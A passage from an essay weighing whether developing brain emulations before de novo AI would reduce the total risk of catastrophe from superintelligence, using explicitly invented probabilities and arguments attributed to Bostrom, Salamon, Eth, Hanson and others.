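|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 2.5 subjective years | 500 | 50,000 |
| Four years | 20 subjective years | 4,000 | 400,000 |

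Twenty years of undisturbed work would be useful, but it is about half a career, and Salamon was counting on something closer to the length of recorded history. Extra copies can make up for some of the missing speed. At the earlier central estimate, a project with a tenth of the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run about 200 emulations. In four calendar years at five times human speed, they would together do 4,000 years of work, although no line of thought could run for more than 20 years. This would cost about $280 billion, which would pay for 700,000 working years from living professionals at $200 an hour.

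The leading emulation project also has to be ahead of companies training de novo AI, which don't need emulations. A project four years ahead of every other emulation project may not be ahead of those companies, and its lead lasts only as long as something holds them back.

A project might even have to give up its lead to make emulation itself safer. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argue that open research and open-source software would probably make emulation safer if engineers can keep the computers that run emulations secure. They tentatively favour openness, but say it may be more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. A project that publishes its methods also helps its rivals catch up, which leaves less time to prepare for the transition after emulation.

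Despite these advantages, Bostrom finds it "very unclear" how the total risks compare. He thinks emulation first should appeal only to someone quite pessimistic about living people's ability to manage AI. Salamon thought the odds were probably better with emulation. Eth also prefers emulation first, because he expects the later move to de novo AI to be much more dangerous than the creation of emulations. He thinks people should judge emulation mainly by how it affects that move.

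### A comparison with invented figures

The earlier comparison of the two orders treated the second transition as a single event. Splitting it up shows what the other routes contribute. Let *R* be the chance that the first transition ends in catastrophe. If the world survives it, each later route has a chance *q* of being the one the civilization takes and a risk *r* of catastrophe, and the chances add up to 100%. The total risk is

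*R* + (1 − *R*) × the sum of *q* × *r* over all the routes.

The figures here are invented. Suppose building de novo AI directly carries a 30% risk, and the transition to emulations carries a 10% risk. Suppose too that emulations are certain to build de novo AI later, but handle it well enough to reduce its risk to 20%. The total risk of emulation first is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20, or 28%, so it is slightly safer than the direct route.

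The emulations could take other routes instead. The last column shows how many percentage points each one adds to or subtracts from the 28%.

| Later route | Chance (*q*) | Risk (*r*) | Effect on total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| De novo AI | 50% | 20% | 0 |
| Self-enhancement | 25% | 15% | −1.1 |
| Brain-derived AI | 15% | 25% | +0.7 |
| A ban on superintelligence | 10% | 5% | −1.4 |

The total risk falls to about 26%, so halving the chance of de novo AI lowers it by less than two percentage points. The ban is the least likely route but lowers the risk most. Brain-derived AI raises the risk because it is more dangerous than the de novo AI it replaces.

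If self-enhancement carries a 30% risk instead of 15%, the total risk rises to about 30%, the same as the direct route, even though the chance of de novo AI has not changed. Avoiding de novo AI therefore reduces the total risk only if the substitute is safer.

Other changes to the figures have larger effects. If emulations could reduce the risk of de novo AI to 10%, the total would fall from 26% to about 22%, a drop more than twice as large as the one from the alternative routes. If the first transition carried a 15% risk instead of 10%, emulation first would be slightly worse than going directly to AI. With numbers like these, how well emulations would handle de novo AI matters more than whether they would ever build it.

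### What each route removes, keeps and adds

Emulations who build de novo AI would at least remove some of the haste of the direct route. Eth suggests that they could also help teach an AI human values. AI can learn values from people's feedback on its behaviour, and a fast emulation could give far more feedback in the same calendar time. Eth also discusses connecting an AI to a human nervous system, so that the person supplies the wishes and the AI works out how to carry them out. An emulation would be easier to connect than a living person, and might keep up with the AI where a living person would slow it down. In the memo, djbinder doubts that emulations would reveal much about human values that people and language models couldn't reveal more cheaply. This objection is fair, since an hour of an emulation's opinions would cost $8,000 or more.

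The original difficulty remains that the AI has no human motives until someone gives it some. Drawing on Hanson's book, Eth expects typical emulations to be more patient and law-abiding than people today and to make fewer mistakes. But emulation would also make the economy far more competitive, and firms might decide they couldn't afford safeguards. The same market would weaken another of Eth's hopes, that people would choose to upload those more ethical than themselves, because employers would copy whoever earned the most.

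Self-enhancement removes the need to give values to a mind that has none. Eth also expects the brain's messy design to slow the process, so other people might have time to stop an emulation who was becoming dangerous. But the world would still end up with a superintelligence whose motives nobody could fully check, and self-enhancement adds the risks of partial value drift and harm to failed copies. Slow progress may also protect people less than it seems to. Salamon warned that edited brains "can become inhuman fast", and an emulation's motives could change well before her abilities alarmed anyone.

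Brain-derived AI removes very little of the risk. Bostrom argues that someone who builds a machine from scratch usually has to know how it works, but someone who copies parts of a brain may not. A faithful emulation can also be built without that understanding, but it comes with human motives, and a machine made of selected parts does not. Eth draws expected safety as a J-shaped curve. As a design becomes more like a brain, safety first falls, because the design gets messier. It is lowest partway, then climbs steeply as the design approaches a complete person.

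Eth thinks clever emulations might see this and wait for a better understood AI. Waiting would take little calendar time, since 50 subjective years at 1,000 times human speed last about 18 days. But the emulations would have to live through all 50 years, with a profitable product available the whole time.

A ban removes the danger of superintelligence for as long as it holds, but leaves every other danger, including any that a safe superintelligence could have prevented. It also adds the danger of tyranny that Shulman saw in perfectly loyal enforcers. Salamon listed four states in which the world might settle: totalitarianism, human extinction, a controlled intelligence explosion and an uncontrolled one. A permanent ban might turn out to be totalitarianism.

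Steady demand for emulated workers may delay a second transition, but it is not an end point in the same way. It also keeps the world in a highly competitive emulation economy for longer, which prolongs the pressure that competition puts on values.

### Where the arithmetic misleads

The formula puts each future on a single route, but one route can lead to another. If emulations that survive self-enhancement go on to build de novo AI half the time, with a risk of 10%, the full risk of self-enhancement is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.5 × 0.10, or about 19%, barely less than the 20% for de novo AI. If a ban that avoids catastrophe still breaks down eventually in 60% of cases, and de novo AI follows with its usual 20% risk, the ban's full risk rises from 5% to about 16%. Together these changes bring the total back to 28%, the same as if the emulations had been certain to build de novo AI from the start.

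An emulation could presumably design AIs, so the emulation route to superintelligence can lead to AI of novel design. Listing the routes separately easily hides this connection. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) treats the two as different ways to create a "seed AI", the system that starts the path to superintelligence, though the model's description includes the possibility that an emulation designs AIs. Separating them is still a sensible way to ask how superintelligence might first arise.

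A government could also pursue two routes at once. It might enhance its inspectors so they could enforce a ban on de novo AI, and it would then take on the risks of both routes.

Counting only catastrophes leaves out futures that are much worse than they should have been. Suppose self-enhancement has a 40% chance of reducing the future's value by a quarter, on top of its 15% chance of catastrophe. If losing a quarter of the value counts as a quarter of a catastrophe, the route's effective risk rises to 25% and the total to about 28%. Many people would give that loss less weight, because a disappointing future still has people in it who can try to improve it. A permanent tyranny might count nearly as much as a catastrophe, and a cruel superintelligence might count more. De novo AI could also go partly wrong, so a fair comparison would have to adjust the 30% in the same way.

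The risks are not independent, either. A world that has survived the first transition has probably shown some competence, which is a reason to lower estimates of the later risks. But anyone who thinks the direct route is very dangerous because people are reckless should also raise their estimates of *R* and the later risks, since emulations are people. Bostrom's condition, pessimism about living humanity, therefore supports emulation first only if the pessimism is about people's speed or intelligence, because pessimism about their character counts against both routes.

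### The case that the routes change the argument

Every route that begins with emulations starts from minds that care about human things, unlike the alternative, which starts from a machine that may not. Even Benson-Tilsen, who opposes emulation research, accepts that a true human emulation would be an aligned or mostly aligned general intelligence. This suggests that the dispute is largely about whether people can reach emulation safely, and less about whether it would be a good place to start.

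The change might also be gradual enough for people to respond. Eth notes that the world already contains seven billion minds of human intelligence and none has taken it over, so a single new emulation probably wouldn't either. The first de novo AI might be far more capable. Bostrom thinks emulation would also give more warning, because it requires scanning facilities, image-processing software and detailed models of neurons, all of which take years to develop, while somebody could reach AI through an unexpected idea. Laws and institutions for emulations could therefore be ready before the first one was run.

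The case for developing emulation first is also supported by Hanson's argument in *Ems Give Longer Human Legacy* that large social systems would then fit human minds for longer. Eth thinks that if a team of gifted, fast-thinking emulations couldn't make de novo AI safe, living people would be even less likely to succeed.

Eth's comparison of the two teams is the strongest of these points, but it considers only their ability, not their circumstances. A brilliant team in a race may do worse than an ordinary team that can take its time. The claim that the change would be gradual also depends on how fast the emulations run. At five times human speed, living people could follow events and step in, but a lead would leave time for very little research. At 1,000 times, there would be time for plenty of research, but the emulations could go through a century of politics in about five weeks. Living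 people can't fully have both the oversight and the research, although emulations watching other emulations at the same speed might.

### The case that they only move the risks

Every route ends with an enhanced Ana, a machine made of brain parts or a worldwide corps of inspectors holding enough power to decide everyone's future. Everyone else would have to trust them based on evidence gathered before they had that power. De novo AI poses the same problem, and human origins reduce it but don't remove it. djbinder calls the safety case for emulations weak, partly because emulations aren't obviously more trustworthy than AI and partly because they aren't a competitive starting point for building superintelligence.

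A fair comparison also has to give living people the same amount of time. Emulations can come first only if something holds back AI for decades, and living researchers could spend those decades learning to make AI safe. Bostrom acknowledges that human nature or civilization might have improved by the time people face the AI transition. If the delay reduced the risk of going directly to AI in the invented example from 30% to 25%, that path would be safer than emulation first, at 26%, even with every alternative route included. The same reply applies to the lead-time argument, because a moratorium long enough to produce emulations would give the whole world the extra time that emulations were supposed to provide.

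Waiting also leaves time for an unrelated catastrophe. If the chance of one is 0.2% per year, waiting 20 years adds about four percentage points of risk, roughly the whole advantage of emulation first in the example. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, includes a similar consideration, that a catastrophe in the meantime could prevent minds in the distant future from ever existing.

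Timing also affects whether anyone should promote emulation now. According to the summary of Bostrom's chapter in *Superintelligence 27*, promoting it makes more sense for someone who expects emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time, is pessimistic about controlling AI, worries little about neuromorphic AI or a second transition, and wants superintelligence neither very early nor very late. The timing condition clearly fails on present trends.

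Salamon also raised the possibility that a partly controlled AI could create the emulations, which would then build a more advanced AI. This would avoid the long wait. By djbinder's estimate, it might take about a year from the arrival of general AI. The emulations would still offer human motives and careful oversight of the more advanced AI. But people would have to control a general AI for that year without help from emulations, and trust it to copy Ana's brain correctly.
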